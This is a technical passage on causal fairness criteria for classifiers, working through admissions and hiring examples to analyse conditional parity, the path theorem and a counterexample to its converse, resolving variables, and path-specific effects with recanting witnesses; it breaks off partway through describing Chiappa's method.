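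The college would now satisfy conditional parity, but it would admit all 50 qualified women and only 26 of the 50 qualified men. The new bias is visible when we intervene to set the department. With everyone in department A, 40% of men and 50% of women would be admitted, and with everyone in department B, 22.5% of men and 50% of women would be. A test for conditional parity would therefore wrongly flag the original college and fail to detect the discrimination in the altered one.

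Analyses of the real Berkeley case often rely on the same comparison. *The Causal Case Against Algorithmic Discrimination* (2022), which proposes a framework for legal audits, claims that comparing admission rates within departments isolates the direct path from gender to admission. This is true in its three-variable graph, where department and decision have no common cause, but not in College II, where the data show gaps within departments although no direct path exists. In College I, the gaps do indicate that gender influences admission, but through hobbies.

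*Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated* (2020) discusses such a comparison in the context of European non-discrimination law and calls it "conditional demographic parity". It treats the similar admission rates within Berkeley's departments as a possible justification for the unequal overall rates. At College II, where the overall rates are equal, the same method would show an apparent bias against women.

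College II is artificial, but its structure is plausible. Bhadane and colleagues suggest that department-specific skills may have influenced both which Berkeley departments people applied to and whether they got in. They also note that Pearl objected to conditioning on department in that case and proposed intervening on it instead. This intervention gives the *controlled direct effect*, the change in the outcome from switching gender while holding department at a chosen value. {D}-fairness requires this effect to be zero for every department.

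### What the admission counts can settle

Nobody can rerun a past admissions round with everyone assigned to one department, so an auditor has to calculate the result from records. If the records contain only counts by gender, department and decision, and department and decision may have a hidden common cause, the auditor can calculate only a range for each admission rate.

For instance, 50 of the 100 women at College II chose department A, which admitted 40 of them and rejected 10. Assigning everyone to A would not change their outcomes. Anywhere from none to all of the other 50 women might be admitted, so the total admitted would be between 40 and 90. The same reasoning gives the other ranges.

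| Everyone assigned to | Women admitted, out of 100 | Men admitted, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| College I, department A | 16 to 36 | 16 to 96 |
| College I, department B | 16 to 96 | 16 to 36 |
| College II, department A | 40 to 90 | 10 to 100 |
| College II, department B | 10 to 60 | 40 to 50 |

The ranges for men and women overlap in every row. Bhadane and colleagues prove that when gender and the decision each have two values, an overlap in every department means that a model in which gender has no direct influence on the decision could have produced the counts. This holds even for College I, where the gaps are 60 percentage points. The counts would rule out such a model if, for example, 60 of 100 women applied to department A and were all admitted, while 60 of 100 men applied to it and were all rejected. If everyone applied there, at least 60 women but at most 40 men would be admitted,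 and no hidden common cause of department and decision could explain the difference.

Recording the common cause narrows the ranges. If qualifications are recorded and there is no other common cause, the auditor of College II can weight the admission rate at each level of qualification by that level's frequency among all applicants. But the admission rate for unqualified men in department A is unknown, because none applied there. If the department would admit such men, the men's rate after assignment to A could be as high as 100%. To obtain 50%, the auditor must assume that department A would treat unqualified men as it treats unqualified women, which is part of what the audit is supposed to establish.

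The auditor can test a trained classifier more directly by entering the record of an unqualified man who applies to department A, even if no such person appears in the data.

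## The path theorem: proof, assumptions and the limits of its converse

The path theorem of Salimi and colleagues has two halves:

- If every directed path from S to O passes through an admissible variable, the classifier is justifiably fair.
- If the probability distribution is faithful to the graph, the converse also holds: a justifiably fair classifier has no directed path from S to O that avoids the admissible variables.

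The first half of the theorem is correct and needs few assumptions. The converse is false as published, because the faithfulness of observed data does not determine what happens after an intervention.

### Checking the condition on a graph

The condition takes three steps to check:

1. Delete every admissible variable, along with all arrows into and out of it.
2. Start at S, follow the remaining arrows forward and mark every variable reached.
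3. If O has a mark, the condition fails. Otherwise it holds.

The search follows each arrow at most once, so it is fast even on a graph with thousands of variables. If there are several sensitive attributes, it starts from all of them. When it reaches O, some of the arrows it followed form a path that avoids the admissible variables.

In two admissions systems, the classifier reads only the score on an entrance test (T). Each department (D) sets its own test, and the user has declared only department admissible. The systems are identical except that system 2 has an extra arrow from hobbies (H) to T, because hobbies such as chess help with the test.

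| | System 1 | System 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Arrows | S → D, S → H, H → D, D → T, T → O | The same, plus H → T |
| Arrows left without D | S → H, T → O | S → H, H → T, T → O |
| Reached from S | H | H, T, O |
| Result | Condition holds | Condition fails along S → H → T → O |

The classifier has the same inadmissible input in both systems, so a list of its inputs is not enough to determine whether the path condition holds. Zheng and colleagues use a simpler test for training data, in which every arrow into the label must come from an admissible variable or from an "additional" one that S does not influence. A classifier whose inputs meet the same requirement satisfies the path condition, but the path condition is more permissive. System 1 satisfies it even though the classifier's input, the test score, is inadmissible and depends on gender, because that dependence runs only through the department.

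In graph theory, a *vertex cut* between two nodes is a set of other nodes whose removal breaks every directed path from one to the other. The path condition requires the admissible set to contain a vertex cut between S and O. *Relaxing Faithfulness with Intervention-Only Causal Discovery* (Mazaheri, Zhang and Uhler, 2026) uses Menger's theorem to find the size of the smallest cut, which equals the largest number of directed paths that share no intermediate variable. In the five-arrow Berkeley graph, S → D → O and S → H → O share no intermediate variable, so the user would have to declare at least two variables admissible. In system 2, the test score alone is enough, because every path ends with T → O. If the classifier takes S itself as an input, no admissible set can meet the condition.

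### Why the condition is sufficient

Setting the variables in K removes every directed path through K, and a process is K-fair if no directed path from S to O remains. The first half of the theorem follows because a path that passes through A also passes through every set K that contains A. Salimi and colleagues prove it in one sentence, writing that the intervention on K "disconnects" S and O. Strictly, the intervention removes only the directed paths between them, but this is enough because S influences O only along directed paths.

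A longer proof gives a stronger result. Let K be any set of variables that contains A, and let k be any values for those variables. For one applicant, we calculate all the variables twice, first with S = 0 and then with S = 1, both times setting K to k and using the same outside factors, such as the applicant's talent. We call S *exposed*, along with every variable that a directed path from S reaches without entering K.

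1. The output O is not exposed. If it were, some directed path from S to O would avoid K and therefore A, which contradicts the path condition.
2. A variable outside K with an exposed parent is itself exposed, because one more arrow extends the path. The parents of an unexposed variable outside K are therefore all in K or unexposed.
3. Now go through the variables in an order that puts causes before effects. Each unexposed variable outside K is the same function of the same parent values and outside factors in both calculations, so it has the same value in both.
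4. This includes O. Switching S does not change the output for this applicant or any other, so the distribution of O is the same for S = 0 and S = 1.

In system 1 with K = {D}, only gender and hobbies are exposed. Switching an applicant's gender may change the hobby, but the applicant still takes the same department's test with the same talent and gets the same score.

*A Calculus for Causal Relevance* (Bonet, 2001) proves a general version of this result. There, X is irrelevant to Y given Z if, once Z is fixed, changing X never changes Y, whatever the background conditions and whatever other variables are fixed. Bonet shows that if X is relevant to Y given Z, some directed path from X to Y avoids Z. Substituting S, O and A for X, Y and Z shows that the path condition makes the sensitive attribute irrelevant to the output given A, for every individual. Fixing further variables corresponds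 to choosing a larger set K.

The path condition thus guarantees more than justifiable fairness, which compares only rates. The college that secretly tosses a coin, admitting women on heads and men on tails, is justifiably fair even though every decision depends on the applicant's gender. It fails the path condition because its graph contains the arrow S → O.

### What the proof needs

The graph must show every directed route from S to O. A missing arrow can make an unfair classifier pass. Someone who overlooks H → T, for instance, will mistake system 2 for system 1. An extra arrow can cause a false alarm but never a false pass. If a route runs through a variable that the database does not record, an arrow must replace that part of the route. For example, if gender affects how much encouragement applicants get from teachers, and encouragement affects test scores, a graph without encouragement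 needs an arrow S → T.

The graph must have an arrow into O from every input the classifier reads. If the classifier receives applicants' first names and the graph omits them, the check will miss the path from gender through the name to the output.

The proof also assumes that setting some variables leaves the functions for all the others unchanged. For example, if assigning everyone to computer science made the department rewrite its test to favour men, a graph of the old admissions process would not describe the result. Finally, the proof requires an ordering of the variables with causes before effects, which exists because the graph has no cycles. Bonet's version allows cycles if the equations have exactly one solution under every intervention.

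Several common assumptions are unnecessary:

| Assumption | Why the first half does without it |
|---|---|
| Faithfulness | The proof concludes from a missing path that there is no influence. It never concludes from a path that there is one. |
| Known or linear functions | It uses only the list of variables that each function takes. |
| No hidden common causes | It holds the outside factors fixed, so two variables may share them. Bonet's models put all of them into one shared background variable. |
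| No causes of S | Setting S deletes any arrows into it. |
| Data on every combination of values | It calculates nothing from data. |

Hidden common causes still matter when estimating the size of an influence from records, as the wide ranges for Colleges I and II showed.

### The published proof of the converse

For the converse, Salimi and colleagues suppose that a classifier is justifiably fair although a directed path from S to O avoids A. They intervene to fix the set K of all variables not on this path. K contains all of A, so the classifier must be K-fair. They argue that the intervention leaves a graph with only the single path from S to O. They also assume that S has no parents, so setting S is the same as conditioning on it. Because the distribution is faithful, O must then depend on S, which contradicts K-fairness.

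The claim that only one path remains is not always true. Suppose no variable is admissible in the five-arrow Berkeley graph and the chosen path is S → H → D → O. All the variables are on the path, so K is empty and the arrows S → D and H → O remain. Choosing a shortest path that avoids A fixes this, because an extra arrow between two of its variables would create either a shorter path or a cycle, and both are impossible.

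The appeal to faithfulness is a more serious problem. Salimi and colleagues define faithfulness for the distribution of the observed data, but their last step applies it to the distribution that results from fixing K. Faithfulness of the first distribution does not in general imply faithfulness of the second, since different mechanisms can produce the same dependence among variables but respond differently to fixing one of them. The switch is easy to miss because the final inequality compares P(O = o | S = 0) with P(O = o | S = 1) and leaves out do(K = k).

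### A counterexample

A college interviews its applicants and places each in band 0, 1 or 2. It admits (O) those who reach the top band (N = 2) and have taken a required course (C = 1). The type of school an applicant attended (M) influences both their band and whether they took the course. Gender (S) directly influences only the type of school. The graph has five arrows, S → M, M → N, M → C, N → O and C → O. The user declares only the course admissible.

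| School type | Men | Women | Band 0 | Band 1 | Band 2 | Took the course |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 20% | 60% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 20% | 50% | 20% | 60% | 20% | 70% |
| 2 | 30% | 30% | 10% | 20% | 70% | 50% |

The columns for men and women show how each gender is distributed across the types of school, and the remaining columns describe the applicants from each type. Band and course are independent given the type of school.

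The path S → M → N → O avoids the course, so the graph fails the check. Now suppose that everyone takes the course. The college admits whoever reaches the top band, which gives

$$P(O=1 \mid do(S=0), do(C=1)) = 0.5 \times 0.2 + 0.2 \times 0.2 + 0.3 \times 0.7 = 0.35$$

$$P(O=1 \mid do(S=1), do(C=1)) = 0.2 \times 0.2 + 0.5 \times 0.2 + 0.3 \times 0.7 = 0.35$$

If nobody takes the course, the college admits no one. It is therefore {C}-fair. Justifiable fairness also requires K-fairness for the three larger sets that contain C:

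| K | Admission rate with C = 1, for men and women alike |
|---|---|
| {C} | 35% |
| {C, M} | 20%, 20% or 70%, depending on the type of school |
| {C, N} | 100% in the top band, 0% in the others |
| {C, M, N} | 100% in the top band, 0% in the others |

When C = 0, every rate is zero, so the college is justifiably fair even though a directed path from gender to admission does not pass through the only admissible variable.

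This would not refute the theorem if the observed distribution were unfaithful. An auditor might look for a hidden independence between gender and admission among applicants who took the course, but there is none:

$$P(O=1 \mid S=0, C=1) = \frac{0.5 \times 0.2 \times 0.2 + 0.2 \times 0.7 \times 0.2 + 0.3 \times 0.5 \times 0.7}{0.5 \times 0.2 + 0.2 \times 0.7 + 0.3 \times 0.5} = \frac{0.153}{0.39} \approx 0.392$$

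$$P(O=1 \mid S=1, C=1) = \frac{0.2 \times 0.2 \times 0.2 + 0.5 \times 0.7 \times 0.2 + 0.3 \times 0.5 \times 0.7}{0.2 \times 0.2 + 0.5 \times 0.7 + 0.3 \times 0.5} = \frac{0.183}{0.54} \approx 0.339$$

The converse fails here even though the distribution is faithful, meaning that its only independences are those the graph implies. The five variables form ten pairs, and each pair has eight possible conditioning sets drawn from the other variables. Of these 80 possible independences, the graph implies 17, and the other 63 all fail in this distribution. Even gender and interview band are dependent, because 28% of men and 40% of women are in the middle band.

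### Why the influence disappears

Gender shifts applicants between school types 0 and 1, but the same share of applicants from each type reaches the top band. The share is much higher for school type 2, but gender does not affect how many people attend it. Gender therefore has no effect on the top band along this path, even though gender influences school type and school type influences the interview band. Two paths cannot be cancelling each other out, because only one remains after the intervention.

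The example needs at least three types of school. With only two, the effect of gender on the share in the top band would be the gap between men and women in attending one of the types, multiplied by the gap between the two types in reaching the top band. This product is zero only if at least one of the gaps is zero.

Conditioning on the course changes the mix of schools. Type 2 applicants are 38% of the men who took the course but 28% of the women who took it, because so many women took it at type 1 schools. The men who took it therefore do better in interviews than the women who took it. If everyone had to take the course, type 2 applicants would be 30% of each gender and the interview gap would disappear.

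The percentages don't determine whether gender affects individual applicants' results. Suppose that switching gender would move 30% of applicants between school types 0 and 1 and leave the rest at the same type. If the same people would reach the top band at either type, gender would change no one's result once everyone has taken the course. But if no one would reach it at both types, 40% of those who moved would gain or lose a place in the top band. Gender would then change the result for 12% of all applicants, with equal numbers gaining and losing.

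A finer graph separates the two cases. One variable records whether an applicant attended a type 2 school, another records whether everyone else attended type 0 or type 1, and a third records whether the applicant reached the top band. If the same people would reach the top band at types 0 and 1, gender influences only the choice between those types, and that choice affects admission only through the course, so the finer graph passes the check. If different people would reach the top band at the two types, an arrow runs from that choice to the top band, and the check fails. The original graph fails in both cases because it has a single arrow for the whole influence of school on interview band.

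### What repairs the converse

With no admissible variables, the published converse is true if S has no parents. Setting S is then the same as conditioning on it, and no other variable needs to be fixed. In a faithful distribution, any directed path from S to O makes the two dependent, so ∅-fairness fails. Salimi and colleagues use this case to argue that, under faithfulness, interventional fairness implies fairness to individuals, and their argument still holds.

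Ordinary faithfulness is also enough if setting the admissible variables gives the same rates as conditioning on them. A directed path that avoids A stays active after conditioning on A. In a faithful distribution, men and women with the same admissible values must therefore have different rates for at least some of those values, and the same difference would appear under the intervention. Setting and conditioning can give different rates when an inadmissible variable influences both an admissible variable and, by another route, the output, as school type does in the counterexample and hobbies do in the five-arrow Berkeley graph.

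The general repair is to assume faithfulness after interventions as well. Suppose that whenever a directed path from S to O avoids a set K containing A, there is at least one combination of values k for which

$$P(O=o \mid do(S=0), do(K=k)) \neq P(O=o \mid do(S=1), do(K=k))$$

for some output o. One combination has to be enough, because some values can hide any influence. In the counterexample, no gender gap could appear with C = 0, since the college would reject everyone. Under this assumption the converse takes one line: if a path avoids A, then K-fairness fails for K = A.

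The assumption is stronger than the converse requires, since it makes A-fairness and justifiable fairness equivalent. It would exclude the two-department college, which is fair with only qualification fixed but unfair with department fixed too. A narrower assumption allows that college by requiring a difference only when K contains all the variables off a shortest path that avoids A, which is the set the published proof needs.

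Researchers who learn causal graphs from experiments already state such assumptions separately. *Differentiable Causal Discovery from Interventional Data* (2020) adds a condition on interventions to ordinary faithfulness, and *Characterization and Learning of Causal Graphs from Hard Interventions* (2025) assumes faithfulness for the distributions that the interventions produce. *Deriving Causal Order from Single-Variable Interventions* (Chevalley, Schwab and Mehrjou, 2024) defines *interventional faithfulness*, which requires an intervention on one variable to change the distribution of every variable downstream. The college in the counterexample satisfies this definition. Setting gender alone changes the distributions of school type, interview band, course and admission. The definition rules out the college only when it is applied to the system in which everyone has already taken the course.

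Mazaheri and colleagues propose a weaker assumption that allows paths to cancel. It applies only when the one remaining directed path between two variables is a single arrow, and it then requires that changing the first variable changes the second. The counterexample also satisfies this assumption, since each of its arrows has a detectable effect of its own. Assumptions about single arrows therefore do not guarantee that a variable at the start of a chain of arrows affects the one at the end.

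### Cases where a path always means unfairness

If a deterministic classifier really uses S as an input, switching S changes the output for some values of the other inputs. When K contains all variables other than S and O, fixing the other inputs at those values shows that K-fairness fails, without assuming faithfulness. The exception is an output that also depends on an unrecorded random factor, like the college's coin.

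The converse also holds in linear models, where each variable is a weighted sum of its parents plus noise and every arrow has a non-zero weight. After one fixes everything off a shortest path, the effect of S on O is the product of the weights along that path, and this cannot be zero. Cancellation elsewhere makes no difference. A three-variable model that Mazaheri and colleagues use shows how this works:

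$$X_2 = \alpha_{12}X_1 + N_2, \qquad X_3 = \alpha_{13}X_1 + \alpha_{23}X_2 + N_3$$

where N₂ and N₃ are independent noise. Let α₁₂ = 2, α₂₃ = 0.5 and α₁₃ = −1. Raising X₁ by one unit changes X₃ by −1 + 0.5 × 2 = 0, so the two paths cancel. With X₂ fixed, however, the same change lowers X₃ by 1. If X₁ is the sensitive attribute and X₃ the output, the system passes a test for K = ∅ and fails for K = {X₂}. Justifiable fairness covers both sets when no variable is admissible.

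The result does not extend to every classifier built on a linear score, because many classifiers turn the score into a yes-or-no decision. In the counterexample, gender affects only which of the lower two bands an interview result falls in, and the decision treats those two bands the same.

### How common are the exceptions?

An exact failure of the converse requires a numerical coincidence. In the counterexample, the gender gap in admission rates when everyone takes the course is 0.3 times the difference between the top-band rates of school types 0 and 1, so it is zero only if those two rates are equal. If type 1 schools sent 21% of applicants to the top band instead of 20%, the admission rates would be 35.2% for men and 35.5% for women, and the college would no longer be justifiably fair, as the converse implies.

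The usual defence of faithfulness rests on such arithmetic. *On the Interventional Kullback-Leibler Divergence* (2023) cites a textbook theorem that almost all distributions compatible with a graph are also faithful to it. Chevalley and colleagues prove that their condition for interventions holds with probability one in linear models whose weights are drawn independently from a continuous distribution.

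Neither result establishes how often exceptions occur in systems that were designed or have adapted to their surroundings. Mazaheri and colleagues argue that cancellation is very likely in practice because control systems produce it. In their example, one gene affects a second both directly and through a third, which compensates for changes and keeps the second gene's activity stable. Training a classifier to equalise two groups' outcomes may also adjust its weights until influences cancel.

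Faithfulness has to hold with some margin to be useful for testing, because an auditor with limited data cannot distinguish 35.2% from 35.5%. Mazaheri and colleagues cite a 2013 result by Uhler and others that models too close to a violation can fill a large part of the space of possible models. Faithfulness with a margin is therefore a strong assumption, even though exact violations have probability zero. A path that avoids A can have an effect of any size, including one too small to matter.

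### What to do about a surviving path

Other papers repeat the converse without noting the gap. *The Fairness Field Guide* (2022) states that it holds if the distribution is faithful to the graph. In *CausalPre*, Zheng and colleagues' verdict on the hiring classifier also requires faithfulness after the intervention, not only in the dataset. Their method for cleaning data relies only on the first half of the theorem, so the gap does not affect its guarantee. The gap also does not affect Salimi and colleagues' test for cases where the graph is unknown, because they prove it separately, without assuming faithfulness. The test uses the output's *Markov boundary*, the smallest set of variables that makes all the others uninformative about the output.

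A path that avoids A suggests that a classifier may be unfair but does not prove it. The path may include an arrow that someone drew out of caution, or the influence of S may stop partway along it, as in the counterexample. An auditor can check by fixing the set K of variables off the path, which includes A, and comparing the output for different values of S. The classifier's function is known, so the auditor needs data or experiments only for the links from S to its inputs. If the output differs for any setting of K, the classifier is not justifiably fair. Finding no difference for this K does not prove that it is, because the condition must hold for every set that contains A.

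Someone who treats the path condition as a requirement will reject some classifiers that are justifiably fair. To satisfy the condition with only the course admissible, the college would have to stop using interviews, so that gender could affect admission only through the course. If it then admitted everyone who had taken the course, it would accept 39% of men and 54% of women, compared with 15.3% and 18.3% before. The new rule would satisfy the condition, but the gap between men's and women's admission rates would grow from 3 to 15 percentage points.

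## Path-specific effects and resolving variables

Kilbertus and colleagues used the same graph condition to define non-discrimination two years before Salimi and colleagues proved the path theorem. Other researchers let the user judge whole paths instead of variables, and measure how much influence the objectionable paths carry. Judging paths allows finer distinctions, but the resulting quantities can be impossible to calculate even from unlimited data.

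### Resolving variables and proxies

Kilbertus and colleagues call a variable *resolving* if S influences it in a way the user accepts as non-discriminatory. A variable that is not resolving shows *unresolved discrimination* if some directed path from S reaches it without passing through a resolving variable. If the resolving variables are the admissible set A, an output without unresolved discrimination is one that satisfies the path condition.

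The definition contains no probabilities, so a path counts as discrimination even if S has no effect on O through it. If there are no resolving variables, the definition forbids every directed path from S to O but still allows the two to be correlated through a common cause. If the label Y is the only resolving variable, it becomes a causal counterpart of *equalized odds*, a statistical criterion that requires O to be independent of S given Y.

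Kilbertus and colleagues call this the skeptic's viewpoint, because every path is suspect unless a resolving variable justifies it. From the opposite, benevolent viewpoint, every path is acceptable unless it passes through a proxy, such as a first name. They say an output shows *potential proxy discrimination* if a directed path from S reaches it through a proxy. The table applies both viewpoints to the Berkeley graph after adding the direct arrow S → O and school grades G, which are neither a resolving variable nor a proxy.

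| Path | Skeptic, with department D resolving | Benevolent, with hobby H a proxy |
|---|---|---|
| S → D → O | Accepted | Accepted |
| S → H → O | Objectionable | Objectionable |
| S → H → D → O | Accepted | Objectionable |
| S → G → O | Objectionable | Accepted |
| S → O | Objectionable | Accepted |

Potential proxy discrimination is called "potential" because a predictor can use a proxy to cancel the proxy's own influence. Suppose a first name P raises a recruiter's rating X by βP. The score λ(X − βP) subtracts the name's effect, so intervening on the name does not change the score. The score has potential proxy discrimination but satisfies proxy fairness, the interventional condition that the two-department college also satisfied.

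### One distribution, two verdicts

Both the skeptic and the benevolent observer need a graph. Kilbertus and colleagues prove that no *observational* criterion, meaning one based only on the joint distribution of the variables, can determine in general whether a predictor shows unresolved discrimination. This holds even if the user has named the resolving variables and the predictor is the best possible. Their proof uses two systems in which S and Y take the values −1 and 1, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ).

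| | System 1 | System 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Attribute | S is a fair coin | S is a fair coin |
| Next | X₁ is normal around S + 1 with probability σ(2S), otherwise around S − 1 | Y = 1 with probability σ(2S) |
| Next | Y = 1 with probability σ(2X₁) | X₂ is normal around Y |
| Last | X₂ = X₁ − S | X₁ = S + X₂ |
| Best score | X₁ | S + X₂ |

All the normal distributions have variance 1. In system 2, the odds of a positive label given the attribute are e^(2S), and observing X₂ multiplies them by e^(2X₂). The result is e^(2(S + X₂)), or e^(2X₁), as in system 1. The distribution of X₁ for each value of S also matches, so the two systems produce identical data and scores.

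Now let X₁ be resolving. The score in system 1 reads only X₁, so it shows no unresolved discrimination. The score in system 2 reads S and X₂, and two paths reach it without passing through X₁: S → O and S → Y → X₂ → O. (The printed proof writes the second score as X₁ too. The numbers are the same, but a score that read X₁ alone would have no unresolved path.)

In this pair, the verdict depends entirely on which inputs the score uses. Whoever built the predictor can tell which these are, but an outside auditor who sees only records and scores cannot. System 2 also violates faithfulness, since Y is independent of S given X₁ despite the arrow S → Y. Kilbertus and colleagues reply that such violations arise naturally when people design predictors, and their own method for removing discrimination relies on cancellation.

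### A score that cancels the influence

Suppose a company scores job applicants on an entrance test (A), which is admissible, and on an interviewer's rating (I), which is not. The interviewer knows the test result. S is 0 or 1, and N_A and N_I are independent noise with mean zero:

$$A = 2S + N_A, \qquad I = 3S + A + N_I, \qquad O = A + 0.5I$$

With the test result fixed, moving an applicant from group 0 to group 1 raises the rating by 3 points and the hiring score by 1.5. Kilbertus and colleagues give a general recipe for removing such an effect. If an inadmissible input is X = αS + βE + noise, where E is the resolving variable, and the score contains λX, they add the term −λαS. Here α = 3 and λ = 0.5, so the new score is

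$$O' = A + 0.5I - 1.5S$$

With the test fixed at a, the score equals 1.5a + 0.5N_I whatever the value of S, so it is A-fair. With the rating also fixed at i, the score equals a + 0.5i − 1.5S, which is 1.5 points lower for group 1, so it is not justifiably fair. It also fails the path condition because S is a direct input. The score exhibits unresolved discrimination under Kilbertus and colleagues' definition, although they present the recipe as a way to avoid it. They distinguish a forbidden path from a forbidden effect for proxies, but use one name for both when discussing resolving variables.

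It is debatable whether the new score is fair. An applicant with a test result of 10 and a rating of 20 would receive 20 points in group 0 but 18.5 in group 1. However, interviewers add 3 points for members of group 1, so the same rating indicates a weaker interview. If the equations are right, no applicant's score would change with their group once the test result is fixed. The score still fails justifiable fairness because that criterion also considers an intervention on the rating, which removes the interviewers' bias but leaves the correction for it in place. The same requirement revealed the problem in the example of the two-department college.

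If the score is not allowed to use S as an input, the only fix Kilbertus and colleagues find in this model is to drop the rating. Dropping it also removes the influence along S → A → I → O, which the user had accepted.

Their constraint is weaker than A-fairness in one respect, because they draw the resolving variable at random from its distribution in the population instead of fixing it at each value in turn. In the two-department college, with department as the resolving variable, a random draw sends half of the applicants to each department, as the applicants' own choices did, so the college passes although it is not {D}-fair.

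### Effects along chosen paths

A *path-specific effect* is the change in the output when S changes along some paths and keeps its old value along the others. One can write it with *nested counterfactuals*, in which one hypothetical value appears inside another. Let A(s) be the test result a person would have in group s, and let I(s, a) be the rating that person would get in group s with test result a. The effect along S → I → O is

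$$E[O(A(0), I(1, A(0)))] - E[O(A(0), I(0, A(0)))]$$

The interviewer reacts to the applicant as a member of group 1, but the test result stays what it would have been in group 0.

In a linear model, each path contributes the product of the weights on its arrows.

| Path | Product of weights | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| S → A → O | 2 × 1 | 2 |
| S → I → O | 3 × 0.5 | 1.5 |
| S → A → I → O | 2 × 1 × 0.5 | 1 |
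| All paths | | 4.5 |

If the test is admissible, both paths through it are acceptable and the objectionable influence is 1.5. Someone might instead object to everything that passes through the rating, perhaps because interviewers give too much weight to a test result they have already seen. Then S → A → I → O is objectionable too, which raises the objectionable influence to 2.5. This second rule treats the rating as a proxy. *The Causal Fairness Field Guide* describes a definition by Zhang and others that follows the same rule. The user lists "redlining" attributes, which the law does not permit as grounds for a decision, and indirect discrimination is the effect along all paths through any of them.

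The legal idea behind path-specific effects is that an employer should act the same way if the employee were of another race and everything else were the same. Nabi and Shpitser (2017), in *Fair Inference On Outcomes*, point out that "the same" is ambiguous for variables that race influences. They take it to mean that each such variable keeps the value it would have had under the person's actual race. The resulting *natural direct effect* differs from the controlled direct effect, which holds each such variable at a value the investigator picks for everyone.

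The natural version also lets us define indirect effects. Avin, Shpitser and Pearl (2005), in *Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects*, note that there is no controlled indirect effect, because it is unclear at which values to hold the other variables. They define the effect for any chosen set of arrows by modifying the model so that arrows outside the set behave as if S had kept its old value.

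### The recanting witness

A quantity is *identifiable* if the available data and the graph determine its value. Avin and colleagues found that some path-specific effects are not identifiable even with data from every possible experiment on the variables in the graph. The cause is a variable that lies on both a chosen and an unchosen path. They call it a *recanting witness* because it must behave as if S were 1 along one path and as if S were 0 along another.

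A variable R other than S is a recanting witness if a chosen path goes from S through R to O, while another directed path from R to O is outside the chosen set. *Graphical models for mediation analysis* (2018) states that in a causal DAG without hidden variables, a path-specific effect is identifiable if and only if it has no recanting witness.

Their medical example concerns AZT, an AIDS drug that can cause pneumonia and headaches. Doctors treat the pneumonia with antibiotics and the headaches with painkillers. An investigator wants to know how AZT would affect survival if patients took antibiotics only as often as they would without AZT. Pneumonia is a recanting witness because it affects survival both directly and through the antibiotics. The same question about painkillers has an answer, because in this graph headaches affect survival only through the painkillers.

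A similar problem arises in admissions when coaching (M) improves applicants' test results (A) and also earns them a letter of recommendation. The university permits the path S → M → A → O but forbids S → M → O, the path through the letter. Suppose that all coached applicants pass the test and no one else does. The university admits everyone who has passed or has a letter, and tosses a fair coin for everyone else. Two thirds of applicants in group 0 receive coaching, compared with one third in group 1. Both populations below fit these figures.

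| Share of applicants | Population 1: coached in group 0, in group 1 | Population 2: coached in group 0, in group 1 |
|---|---|---|
| One third | No, yes | Yes, yes |
| One third | Yes, no | Yes, no |
| One third | Yes, no | No, no |

This pattern comes from the pair of models in Avin and colleagues' proof. An experiment can place each applicant in only one group, so it can reveal the two coaching rates but not how many applicants would receive coaching whichever group they were placed in.

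In group 0, the university admits five sixths of applicants in either population. The effect along the forbidden path is the change in this admission rate when applicants have the letters they would have in group 1 but keep the test results they would have in group 0. In population 1, everyone then has a letter or a pass, so the university admits them all and the effect is one sixth. In population 2, a third of applicants have neither, the university still admits five sixths, and the effect is zero. The auditor cannot determine which answer is right from any data on these variables.

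Fixing the test result by intervention avoids the problem, because coaching then has only one remaining route to the decision. If everyone failed the test, the university would admit everyone with a letter and half of the rest:

$$P(O=1 \mid do(S=0), do(A=\text{fail})) = \tfrac{2}{3} + \tfrac{1}{2} \times \tfrac{1}{3} = \tfrac{5}{6}$$

$$P(O=1 \mid do(S=1), do(A=\text{fail})) = \tfrac{1}{3} + \tfrac{1}{2} \times \tfrac{2}{3} = \tfrac{2}{3}$$

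Both populations give these rates, so the university is not A-fair in either. With the test fixed at a fail, group 1 is at a disadvantage because fewer of its members have letters. By contrast, the path-specific effect in population 1 favours group 1, because the applicants who would lose their letters keep the passes they would have had in group 0. So although A-fairness is easier to calculate than a path-specific effect, it does not approximate one.

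*On the magnitude, sign and ranking of recanting-twin path-specific effects* (2026) sets out which parts of a total effect remain identifiable. It considers an exposure that influences an outcome directly, through Z, through M, and through Z and then M. The effects along the two paths that start with the arrow into Z cannot be identified separately without stronger assumptions, but their sum can. In the hiring example, Z is the test. Without assuming linearity, an auditor could therefore calculate the effect along S → I → O, which is 1.5, but could not separate S → A → O from S → A → I → O. The figure of 2.5 depends on linear equations, which Avin and colleagues mention as an exception to their result.

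Hidden common causes can also make a path-specific effect unidentifiable. Causal graphs can show these causes as two-headed arrows, and variables connected by such arrows form a *district*. According to *A Unified Graphical Criterion for Characterizing the Causal Interpretation* (2025), Ilya Shpitser extended the recanting-witness criterion to this case in 2013. Under the extended criterion, an effect is not identifiable if a chosen path enters a district through one variable and an unchosen path enters the same district through another.

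Even without a recanting witness, identifying a path-specific effect requires certain variables to be independent across different counterfactual worlds, an assumption listed in *Proximal Mediation Analysis with Hidden Recanting Witnesses* (2026). A causal DAG with independent outside factors implies this independence, but no experiment can check it because nobody can observe the same person in both groups. A-fairness does not need this assumption because it concerns one intervention at a time.

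### Predictors with path constraints

Nabi and Shpitser turn a path-specific effect into a constraint on training. The user chooses the objectionable paths and a tolerated range for their effect. Among distributions in which the effect lies within that range, the method searches for the one closest to the real distribution, and it makes predictions from this "fair world". New applicants come from the real world, so the method uses only the variables whose distribution the constraint leaves unchanged and averages over the rest.

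The main example is a fire department that considers an applicant's gender, number of children and performance on a strength test. Gender is allowed to influence hiring through strength, but not directly or through the number of children. The formula printed for this example measures the effect along gender → strength → decision, the acceptable path. To match the stated aim, the constraint should apply to the total effect minus the effect along this path.

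That remainder includes the path gender → children → strength → decision, which would be acceptable if the strength test were an admissible variable. With path-specific effects, however, accepting this path while forbidding gender → children → decision makes the number of children a recanting witness.

When hidden common causes make an effect unidentifiable, Nabi and Shpitser suggest measuring those causes, calculating bounds, or constraining a larger set of paths whose joint effect is identifiable. The last option limits discrimination only if the added paths do not offset the original ones. *Optimal Training of Fair Predictive Models* (Nabi, Malinsky and Shpitser, 2022) later made training easier by rewriting the likelihood so that the constraints apply directly to its parameters.

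Chiappa (2019), in *Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness*, objects that averaging discards information about individuals. Her method corrects each person's record instead. Take an applicant from group 1 with a test result of 10 and a rating of 20, and suppose that only S → I → O is objectionable:

1. Infer the noise in the rating: 20 − 3 − 10 = 7.
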